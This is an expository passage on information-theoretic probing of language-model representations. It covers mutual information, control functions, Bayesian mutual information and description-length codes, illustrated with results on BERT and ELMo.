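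This doesn't establish the premise for BERT, because the theorem covers only models that read from left to right. Such models also violate the token-level version of the assumption, because a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Love" therefore has the same vector at the start of "love is blind", where it is a noun, and "love thy neighbour", where it is a verb. That vector has less information about the tag than the full sentence has, and no probe can recover what is missing. The equality still holds for the last token's vector, or for all the vectors together. BERT avoids the problem by reading in both directions.

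Finite precision is a separate difficulty, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. A computer can store only finitely many different vectors, so some of the infinitely many possible sentences would have to share one. But the inputs that BERT can accept need not share vectors, because there are enough for each input to have its own. The multilingual version that they probed accepts at most 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 120,000, so roughly 8,600 bits are enough to specify any input. One of its vectors has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits.

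In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested whether rounding causes collisions in practice by running prompts drawn from 100,000 texts through Llama and Qwen models at 16-bit precision. He found no collisions, even after rounding the stored vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the stored vectors, and a model with coarse weights can still compute finely graded activations. Von Strauss notes that the proofs concern an idealised model with real-valued weights and do not cover low-precision training.

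A few collisions would only turn the equality into a near-equality, because when two sentences share a vector, an ideal observer loses information only about the tags on which they differ. The uniqueness premise is close enough to true for real text that it doesn't undermine the argument.

Even when a prompt's vector is unique, the prompt may not be easy to read from it. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. Their algorithm needs the vectors at every position, and it runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces a matching vector. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) instead trained a decoder to reconstruct a passage from a single final-layer vector. With BERT-large, the decoder recovered 40% of the tokens in 16-token passages and about 6% in 512-token passages.

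Badger concludes that language-model embeddings contain "relatively little input information", while Nikolaou and colleagues call the vectors lossless and write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". The findings are compatible because the two papers use different standards for what counts as information, and only Nikolaou and colleagues' standard is mutual information.

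### What a perfect probe would measure

If the vectors are unique, a perfect probe on BERT would measure I(T; S), the extent to which an English sentence determines the tags of its words, which is a fact about English. A perfect probe on RoBERTa would give the same number. A perfect probe on the last-token vectors of an untrained decoder would too, since the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues already holds at random initialisation. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

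Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a version of this argument for reasoning models. If a mathematical problem has exactly one correct answer, the question determines it, so H(answer | question) = 0. Training therefore cannot add information about the answer beyond what the question contains, but it can change whether the model is able to compute the answer, which they call "computational accessibility".

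Causal abstraction, a related method, has a similar problem. Researchers use it to try to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. They map the network's activations onto the algorithm's variables and check that interventions on both have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs give different activations. In the paper's experiments, the match reached 100% on language models with random weights.

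The first half of the 2020 paper advises researchers to improve their probes until the bound is tight, but the second half shows that a tight bound would no longer depend on the encoder. Someone who wants to learn about BERT therefore has to conclude either that mutual information is the wrong target or that real probes are informative because they are imperfect. Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that future work define *ease of extraction* rigorously, which they do not attempt themselves, and add that counting an MLP's layers would not be enough.

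### Control functions and gain

They offer a baseline called a *control function*, which keeps the labels and replaces the representation with a simplified version, c(R). Hewitt and Liang's control tasks replace the labels instead. The paper's control functions remove context. In principle, they map each BERT vector back to its word and then look up a fixed vector for that word, either a fastText vector or a one-hot vector. In practice, the researcher takes the word from the text instead of recovering it from the BERT vector.

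The *gain* is the information that the full representation has beyond the simplified one:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

H(T) cancels, and the data-processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. With perfect probes and these controls, the gain would equal I(T; S | W), the information a sentence gives about a word's tag once the word W is known. This again is a property of the language, and it reflects how often context is needed to determine a word's part of speech.

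To estimate the gain, a researcher trains one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the control's, then subtracts the cross-entropies. Here are some of the paper's part-of-speech results, in bits, for multilingual BERT with fastText as the control:

| Language | Training tokens | H(T) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
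| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

Guessing the tag of a random English word without seeing the word involves 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on BERT's vectors reduces this to 0.23 bits, extracting 3.38 bits, while the best probe on fastText's vectors reduces it to 0.39, extracting 3.22. The estimated gain from context is the difference, 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61 bits.

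The Basque, Tamil and Turkish gains are impossible if taken literally, and the estimates for Finnish, Indonesian and Telugu also came out below zero. A probe's cross-entropy overstates the remaining uncertainty by its divergence, and the gain subtracts one overstated number from another:

true gain = estimated gain + KL(BERT probe) − KL(fastText probe)

So the estimate, unlike the one for mutual information alone, isn't a lower bound and can be too high or too low. For Turkish, the true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe must have fallen short of its ideal by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to finite training data. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Marathi has a positive estimate from fewer than 3,000 tokens and Finnish has a negative one from more than 160,000.

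The positive estimates contain the same kind of error, and the one-hot control shows how large it can be. The one-hot and fastText controls only identify the word, so in theory they have the same mutual information with the tag. But for English, the one-hot control left 0.64 bits of uncertainty, while fastText left 0.39. This 0.25-bit difference is larger than BERT's estimated gain over fastText.

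The fastText probe leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty in English, so context could remove at most 0.39 bits, or 11% of the total, however good the encoder or the probe. Pimentel and colleagues infer that most of the information needed for part-of-speech tagging is in the words themselves and that the task isn't very informative for probing. The upper limit still supports both conclusions because it doesn't rely on the estimated gain.

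They also tested dependency labelling, which depends more on context. The probe receives the vectors of two grammatically linked words and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages. It was largest in English, where H(T) was 4.48 bits and the estimated uncertainty remaining was 0.45 bits with BERT and 1.00 bits with fastText, a gain of 0.55 bits, or 12.2% of H(T). In five languages the gain was below 5%.

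The paper summarises this by saying that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than a simple baseline, which makes context's contribution sound smaller than it is. The 12% is a share of the total uncertainty, and the words alone remove most of that. In English, the BERT probe removed more than half of the one bit of uncertainty that the fastText probe left.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds a measure around this distinction. He places each probe score between a floor, which is what some simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The data-processing inequality guarantees that no representation can exceed the ceiling, so the theorem that seemed to make probing pointless provides a reference point:

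share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, using R² (the share of variance explained) as the score. To weight the studies properly, the model has to infer how much their true effects differ. When Garg moved the model to data in which this was harder to infer, the gain over the floor fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the gain fell because the data contained less to recover, not because the representation had deteriorated. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because he had generated the data. For real text, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the representation look better than it is.

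### Two sources of a low loss

Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's choice between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend it by rearranging the same identity:

probe's cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The task fixes H(T), so a low loss can come from a large I(T; R), meaning that the representation contains a lot of information about the label, or from a small divergence, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. For example, a loss of 0.39 bits on English part of speech can't by itself distinguish an encoder with 3.22 bits of information and a perfect probe from one with all 3.61 bits and a probe that misses 0.39 of them.

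However much the probe learns, its loss can't fall below H(T) − I(T; R), because the divergence can't be negative. A loss near zero therefore requires both an informative representation and a well-trained probe, so the two aren't competing explanations for a single score. The distinction matters more when comparing encoders. If every encoder gives unique vectors, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, then I(T; R) is the same for all of them and their losses can differ only because of the divergence. The divergence, which Pimentel and colleagues treat as measurement error, is then the only term that can distinguish BERT from an untrained network.

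Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe. If a researcher measures both in cross-entropy, the error of each is a difference between two divergences, plus a constant. This derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the representation identifies. The discrepancy adds the same constant for each probe on one encoder, so it does not affect comparisons between those probes, but it could affect comparisons between encoders.

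The experimental support is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, so choosing a probe by one criterion gives little assurance that it does well on the other. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, but those correlations are also close to zero, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18.

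### Limiting the observer's data

The paradox depends on an observer who already knows the true probabilities and can undo any reversible computation for free. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, replace this observer with an agent that starts with a prior and has seen only N labelled examples, written d_N. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

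I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies, which measure how surprised the agent is, on average, by the real labels. In the first, the agent knows only how often each tag occurred among its N examples. In the second, it also sees the vector and uses what it has learned about how vectors relate to tags. The difference between the terms is how much the vector improves the agent's predictions after N examples.

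Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can be negative. The paper illustrates this with two independent variables and an agent that wrongly expects them to match. If the variables are fair coin flips and the agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to a match, its cross-entropy for the second flip is 1 bit without seeing the first and 1.085 bits after seeing it. The Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits because seeing the first flip makes the agent's predictions worse. The true mutual information is zero.

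The data-processing inequality does not hold for such an agent either, because processing can help when data is limited, and this resolves the paradox. BERT's vectors and the raw sentence have the same mutual information with the tags, but an agent with a thousand tagged words may predict the tags far better from the vectors, because BERT has already done processing that the agent would otherwise have to learn to do from examples.

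As N grows, the Bayesian quantity converges to ordinary mutual information if some setting of the probe's weights matches the true probabilities. Otherwise it converges to V-information, the most information that any probe in the chosen family could extract. The limit may therefore be the same for different encoders, which then differ in how quickly the quantity converges. Pimentel and Cotterell propose defining ease of extraction by this speed, based on how much someone needs to know about the task instead of how complex the probe is.

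They traced the curves for part of speech and dependency labelling in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 training sizes from a single example up to the whole corpus. Three findings bear on the theory:

- In English part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors started far behind fastText's and slowly approached them as the data grew. This fits the claim that both have the same mutual information with the tags, and it supports the view that the gap between the two controls in the 2020 paper was estimation error.
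- ALBERT made more information available in English than BERT or RoBERTa did, a difference that ordinary mutual information could not register.
- With very little data on dependency labelling, BERT and its relatives had negative values while fastText's was positive. The agents overfitted the high-dimensional vectors and would have done better to ignore them.

This framework also changes the interpretation of the negative gains from 2020. The Turkish figure of −0.13 bits is impossible as a measure of mutual information, but it can be correct as a description of agents trained on 37,769 tagged words, which predicted parts of speech better from fastText than from multilingual BERT.

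The drawback is that the answer now depends on the agent. The experiments approximated each agent with an ordinary probe, trained on N examples with a penalty on large weights, because the exact Bayesian calculation has no closed form. The probes had zero to two hidden layers, with settings drawn at random. In practice, Bayesian mutual information is therefore a probe's learning curve, measured in bits. The researcher still has to choose the kind of probe, and a single value from the curve means little without the N at which it was measured.

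## Description length: counting the effort a probe needs

Pimentel and Cotterell measured ease of extraction by how quickly an agent learns from examples. A year earlier, Voita and Titov had proposed measuring effort in bits. In a post about the work, Voita (2020) explains the problems with existing fixes. Zhang and Bowman had to shrink the probe's training set before accuracy clearly separated trained encoders from random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to shrink the probe itself to separate real tags from random ones, and a setting chosen so that the probe does badly on one control task might not suit another task.

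### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Alice has a set of representations and their labels, such as ELMo's vectors for every word in a corpus and the words' part-of-speech tags. Bob has the same vectors in the same order, but no tags. Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. Only the length of the message matters, so nobody has to build the transmission system.

Without a probe, Alice needs n log₂ K bits to send Bob n labels of K kinds, or about 5.2 million bits for the 950,028 training tokens of the Penn Treebank. If they shared a probe p, she would need only the summed cross-entropy, −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is a vector and yᵢ its label. But Bob cannot have the probe already, since Alice needed the labels to train it, so she has to send it too. The full codelength is therefore the bits needed for the labels given the probe plus the bits needed for the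 probe.

When the score also counts the bits needed to describe the probe, memorising labels is no longer enough to improve it. A probe that stored every label would leave Alice almost no bits to send for the labels themselves, but she would already be sending them inside the probe. The same reasoning applies to Hewitt and colleagues' function that gives every sentence its own integer. A probe on those integers would have to be a table of labels, and describing the table would take about as many bits as sending the labels directly.

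Mutual information still limits the saving, because no code can average fewer than H(T | R) bits per label. In the published version of their paper, Voita and Titov relate the number of bits needed to encode the labels to mutual information, and identify the number needed to encode the probe with the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined. Two encoders with the same mutual information can therefore have different codelengths.

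### The variational code

The obvious method is to send a two-part message, first the probe's weights and then the labels, but at ordinary 32-bit precision the weights take far too many bits. Voita and Titov's main probe on ELMo has about 2.07 million weights, which would take 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as sending the tags with no probe. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives a similar example for image classifiers.

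Most weights don't need 32 bits. If a weight can change a good deal without affecting the predictions, Alice can send a rough value. In the variational code, she and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Alice then fits a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need a precise value and broad for the rest. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

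where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler term is the cost of the probe, and the other term is the cost of the labels.

The first term comes from the bits-back argument. Alice draws one set of weights θ from β and sends it using a code based on the prior α, which takes −log₂ α(θ) bits plus a constant for the precision. Drawing the weights uses −log₂ β(θ) random bits plus the same constant. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training to find β and work out which random bits she used. Those bits could have carried part of another message, so Alice subtracts them from the number she sent for the weights. The constants cancel, leaving log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) bits, whose average over draws from β is KL(β ‖ α).

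Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight for which β is the same as the prior adds no bits to the description length. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 1.2 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits.

The researcher trains the probe by minimising L_var, the standard loss in variational inference. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours switching off whole neurons, so training also produces a smaller architecture that they can inspect. Blier and Ollivier show that L_var is an upper bound on the ideal Bayesian codelength, and exceeds it by the divergence between β and the true posterior distribution. A long variational code can therefore mean either that the labels are hard to extract or that β approximates the posterior poorly.

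### The online code

The online code conveys the probe without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure. She sends the first block of labels with no model. Both of them train a probe on that block, and because they have the same data and the same seed, they end up with identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, after which both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the labels run out. If tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and θᵢ are the weights learned from them, the codelength is

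L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

with the sum running over every block after the first.

Take eight binary labels, sent in blocks of 1, 1, 2 and 4, and two representations, A and B. The probabilities below are those that each probe gives to the correct label:

| Block | Labels | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
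| 1 | 1 | 0.5 (no probe yet) | 1.00 | 0.5 (no probe yet) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Total | 8 | | 1.53 | | 4.08 |

Encoding the eight labels without a model takes 8 bits. Both probes end at 100% accuracy, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B. Their codelengths differ by a factor of 2.7, mostly because the predictions of the probe on B were still close to chance on the second and third blocks.

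The codelength is also the area under the probe's learning curve, provided the curve shows cross-entropy, so a smaller area is better. On a graph of bits per label against the number of labels already sent, each block is a rectangle whose width is its number of labels and whose height is the average number of bits per label. The codelength is the total area of these rectangles. Learning curves more often show accuracy, in which case a larger area is better.

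In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first of eleven blocks held 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent so far. On the Penn Treebank, the first 950 tags took about 5.5 bits each to encode. The last probe trains on half the corpus and encodes the other half, so the total still depends heavily on how well the probe performs with plenty of data.

Voita and Titov calculate the probe's share of the online codelength by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data. This cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the final probe, while the online codelength is the number needed for someone who doesn't. Suppose that, after training on all eight labels, the probe on A gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and the probe on B gives 0.9. The labels then take 0.12 bits with A's probe and 1.22 with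 B's. Subtracting these from the online codelengths leaves 1.41 bits for A's probe and 2.87 for B's.

Blier and Ollivier had used the same subtraction, but it was only an intuition, since an online code encodes only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of it. On average, the difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights that the same training procedure would produce if the labels varied. The difference also includes the extra bits from poor early predictions, so it tends to overstate the description length of the weights.

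The theorem has a condition that is hard to check. Roughly, the final model must fit its training labels well, and many other sets of labels must lead to the same weights. Yang and colleagues note that the condition fails when a model underfits or memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify the labels. A probe trained on random tags has to memorise them, so the theorem may not cover the control-task half of Voita and Titov's comparison.

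Online codes have their own weakness, called the catch-up phenomenon. A large network can overfit the first few blocks so badly that it predicts worse than uniform guessing, and the extra bits stay in the total code length. One of Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't beat uniform guessing until 5,000. They reduced the problem by switching between models during the transmission.

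### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov first tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word type has one random tag. They deliberately used a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each table cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags. Codelengths are in kbits (thousands of bits).

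| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags take more bits to send. A layer-0 vector identifies only the word, and the word determines the random tag but not always the real one. The probe can therefore predict random tags more accurately, but only by storing thousands of unrelated facts. Real tags take fewer bits if words with the same tag have similar vectors, because one rule can then cover many words.

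Accuracy correctly shows that random tags are easier to predict from the word alone, but it can't show how much the probe had to learn to predict them. Voita and Titov describe this as a case where description length is correct and accuracy is wrong, which seems too strong.

They also write that the codes for random tags are "at least twice larger". This is true for layers 1 and 2, where the ratios range from 5.4 to 6.2, but at layer 0 the ratio is 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.

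Part of the gap comes from the design of the control task and would appear with any encoder. Blier and Ollivier prove that no code can be much shorter than the uniform code for labels drawn independently and uniformly at random. A control task draws one random tag for each word type, so Alice has to send all of those draws whatever vectors Bob has. If a corpus had 40,000 distinct words and the tags had an entropy of 4 bits, the draws alone would take 160,000 bits. The longer code for random tags is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo learned. The change between layers is more informative. From layer 0 to layer 1, the code for real tags shrinks by nearly half because context helps predict them, while the code for random tags grows because word identity becomes harder to read from the vectors.

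### Pruned probes and stable rankings

The variational code also leaves behind a pruned probe. The original has 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the inputs and units that remained after training:

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

If the surviving units are fully connected, the layer-1 probe for real tags keeps about 40,000 of its 2.07 million weights, slightly fewer than the 46,000 in a linear probe. Its accuracy is 97.7%. The probe for random tags keeps about 307,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang had tried several sizes and found that ten hidden units were almost enough for real tags. Here the pruning happens during training, and the researcher doesn't need a control task to decide when to stop.

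Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe architectures that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, all but the two narrowest probes were more accurate on random tags than on real ones. The code for real tags was shorter with all ten probes, and its length varied little, from 159 to 163 kbits for the variational code and from 163 to 173 kbits for the online code.

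The code lengths for random tags varied more. At layer 0 they ranged from 254 to 336 kbits with the variational code and from 275 to 438 kbits with the online code, and the probes with 50 units had the longest codes. Such small probes presumably couldn't store all the random tags, and their errors added more bits than the smaller architecture saved. Voita and Titov say that their method needs no search for probe settings. Their results support this for finding which labels are easier to extract, but the size of the gap in code length still depends on the architecture.

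They also ran the default probe with five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the ranking depended on the seed. The reversal isn't surprising, since 0.1 percentage points is fewer than 60 of the 56,684 test tokens. The codelength was clearly shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 with every seed.

The stability of codelength doesn't determine which layer is better for part of speech. Layer 2 ranked first on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is higher when word identity is hard to read from a layer. Layer 2 also does well by that standard here, since its random tags need the longest code. The codelength for real tags is measured without a comparison to random tags. It is shortest at layer 1, which makes layer 1 the better choice for a researcher who wants to know where tags are easiest to extract,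 and this result is much less sensitive to the seed than accuracy is.

### Trained ELMo against random weights

In the second experiment, Voita and Titov kept the real labels and replaced the encoder, as Zhang and Bowman had done. They compared ELMo with a copy in which they had replaced every weight above layer 0 with random orthonormal matrices. The copy keeps ELMo's trained word vectors, so it is still partly trained, and its random layers still mix information from neighbouring words.

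They used seven tasks in which the probe sees only the vectors of one or two marked stretches of text. In coreference, for example, it has to predict whether "the followers" and "they" refer to the same people. The variational codelengths, in kbits, were:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, trained / random | Layer 2, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 209 / 273 | 252 / 273 |
| Phrase type | 1,181 | 603 / 877 | 719 / 875 |
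| Grammatical dependency | 158 | 80 / 103 | 94 / 103 |
| Named entity type | 40 | 27 / 34 | 30 / 34 |
| Semantic role | 411 | 228 / 306 | 272 / 306 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 54.3 |
| Relation between nouns | 11.5 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.7 |

Trained ELMo has a shorter code than the random encoder in 13 of the 14 comparisons. On part of speech at layer 1, trained ELMo reaches 97.8% accuracy and the random encoder 95.7%, but the random encoder's code is 31% longer. The two random layers have almost identical codelengths on every task, as expected if the differences between layers come from training.

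The exception is coreference at layer 2, where the variational code is 56.8 kbits long for the trained encoder and 54.3 for the random one. The online code is shorter for the trained encoder, at 55 kbits against 65. An ordinary probe also did better on the trained encoder, scoring 92.2% against 90.4% on the random one. The variational probe scored only 90.3% on the trained encoder and 90.5% on the random one, so it failed to extract information that the ordinary probe could. The reversal most likely comes from a loose variational bound and is probably weak evidence about ELMo.

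On part of speech, moving from layer 0 to layer 1 shortens the codelength by 274 kbits in the trained encoder and 210 kbits in the random one, so random mixing of neighbouring words accounts for about three-quarters of the saving. Voita and Titov conclude that the gain from context is at least twice as large in the trained model, measuring gain by the compression factor, which is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. On part of speech, this factor is 23.4 at layer 0, 41.4 with random weights and 54.0 with trained ones. These figures make the trained gain only 1.7 times the random gain, although the ratio does exceed two in the online code.

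### Do the two codes measure the same thing?

Voita and Titov found that their codes agreed, meaning that a probe needed little data whenever it could be small. They concluded that the probe's size and the amount of data it needs reflect one property, which they call the strength of the regularity in the data.

The results for trained ELMo mostly support this, although the two codes rank layers 1 and 2 differently on named entities and noun relations. The codes disagree much more for the random encoder. On phrase type, going from layer 0 to the random layer 1 shortens the variational code by 304 kbits but the online code by only 68. On coreference, the random layer's online code is 65 kbits, longer than layer 0's 60. A probe may be able to find a fairly compact rule in randomly mixed vectors when it has all the data, but need many examples before it predicts well. If so, small probes and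 small training sets measure different kinds of effort.

Blier and Ollivier had found a larger disagreement between the online and variational codes on images. For the labels of MNIST (handwritten digits), their best online code took 4.1 kbits and their best variational code took 22.2. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the codes took 45.3 and 89.0 kbits. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method used there caused the gap. Blier and Ollivier consider that possible, along with imperfect optimisation, but add that even the exact Bayesian code might be longer than the online one. Given these results, a conclusion supported by only one of the codes deserves some suspicion.

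Most researchers will find the online code easier to use, since it needs only an ordinary probe trained on several subsets of the data. Two studies from 2026 used versions of it:

- Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probed the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt for the frequency band of a sine wave. The code was close to 100% shorter than a uniform one after each of the four decoder blocks, but the saving was smaller at the output layer, especially for low frequencies. Accuracy followed the same pattern, so in this case the codelength mostly confirmed what accuracy already showed.
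- Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the code to the importance scores that explanation methods give to words in a prompt. They measured how cheaply these scores could convey whether a language model had answered from a supplied text or from memory. They added codelength because mutual information has no penalty for complexity, and the two measures showed similar trends.

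Pagani and colleagues also ran a control with random labels, and encoding those labels with the probe took at least as many bits as uniform coding. They drew a new label for each example, so the probe had nothing to learn, whereas a probe can learn Hewitt and Liang's word-level tags.

### What a codelength still depends on

With description length, a researcher does not have to decide how large a probe is too large, but still has to choose a family of probes. If the family contains only linear probes, labels that need a curved boundary will have a long code even when an MLP could predict them easily.

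The variational code also needs a prior, which determines which probes take few bits to describe. Voita and Titov's prior gives shorter descriptions to probes that ignore many of their inputs. Suppose an encoder stored part of speech in 5 of the 1,024 numbers in each vector. Rotating all the vectors would spread the same information across every number, and a probe would then need far more inputs. An unpenalised linear probe would do equally well before and after the rotation, but this variational code would probably become longer.

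Hewitt and colleagues argue that penalising a probe's complexity is "analogous to choosing" a family of predictors. A restricted family excludes some probes, while a prior only penalises them, but in both cases the researcher decides in advance which rules count as easy. They still regard description length as complementary to their own measure, which ignores how many examples a probe needs.

In the online code, the training procedure takes the place of the prior. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that this codelength has no explicit penalty for complexity and depends on the learning algorithm. A better optimiser or a different stopping rule can therefore shorten the code without any change to the encoder. Pagani and colleagues ran 100 trials to find the settings with the shortest code. This is a reasonable way to tighten the bound, but it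 brings back some of the tuning that Voita and Titov hoped to avoid.

Description length also depends on the dataset. ELMo's layer 1 needed 85 kbits for part of speech in the first experiment and 209 kbits in the second, mainly because the second corpus had more than twice as many labels to encode. Dividing by the uniform codelength makes such figures easier to compare, but it overstates how much the vectors help when some labels are much more common than others, because a code based only on label frequencies would then beat the uniform one without using the vectors.

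Dividing by the number of labels doesn't remove the dependence on dataset size. Blier and Ollivier cite a classical approximation for a model with d parameters and n labels:

L ≈ n H(T | R) + (d/2) log₂ n

The formula rests on strong assumptions that neural networks usually violate. For the two million weights of Voita and Titov's probe, the second term alone would be about 20 million bits, more than 200 times the codelength they measured. Still, the formula shows why the amount of data matters. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with the logarithm of n, so the second becomes a smaller share of the total as n increases. If two encoders have the same mutual information with the labels, their codelengths per label could differ greatly with a thousand labels but hardly at all with a million.

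## How the amount of probe training data changes the ranking

As the number of labels grows, two encoders can also change places. Zhang and Bowman found an early case when they tagged parts of speech from the first layer of several LSTM encoders. They trained the same kind of MLP probe on all their labelled sentences, on a tenth of them and on a hundredth, with these accuracies (per cent):

| Encoder | All data | 10% | 1% |
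|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Autoencoder | 93.1 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| No encoder: each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

The untrained LSTM beats the autoencoder, which had learned to reproduce its input sentence, by 0.6 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but trails it by 7.8 points with 1%. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from the untrained vectors and memorising the tags that went with each combination, which takes many examples. To support this, they showed that a probe identified neighbouring words better from untrained LSTMs than from any trained encoder.

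### Three measures on one curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's expected loss on new examples, L(n), against the number of training examples, n. The older measures all correspond to some part of this "loss-data curve". A probe's held-out score is the height of the curve at one value of n, with loss used in place of accuracy, which usually rises as loss falls. Mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches as n goes to infinity, provided the probe is flexible enough to match the true probabilities. The length of the online code is the area under the curve from zero to n.

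Suppose we plot probe loss against the number of training examples, n, and representation A's curve starts lower but B's ends lower. The ranking by loss reverses where the curves cross. The ranking by codelength, which is the area under the curve, reverses at a larger n, because B's lower later losses must first offset its higher early ones. Only the limiting loss as n goes to infinity does not depend on n, and nobody can measure it with finite data.

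### A noisy label against the raw bits

Whitney and colleagues give an example in which both reversals happen. Each input is a string of d random bits, labelled 1 if the bits at certain secret positions add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise. One representation is a copy of the label, flipped with some probability below a half, and the other is the raw string.

Take 20 bits and a flip probability of 10%. Copying the noisy label gives 90% accuracy from the start and never any more. With the raw string, every labelled example is an equation about which positions count, and 20 independent equations determine the rule exactly. Before that, the probe can work out a new label only if the new string is a sum (modulo 2) of strings it has already seen. After 10 independent examples this holds for one string in 1,024, and after 19 it holds for half of them. If both probes do as well as possible, the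 averages are:

| Examples | Accuracy, noisy label | Accuracy, raw bits | Codelength, noisy label | Codelength, raw bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 4.7 bits | 10.0 bits |
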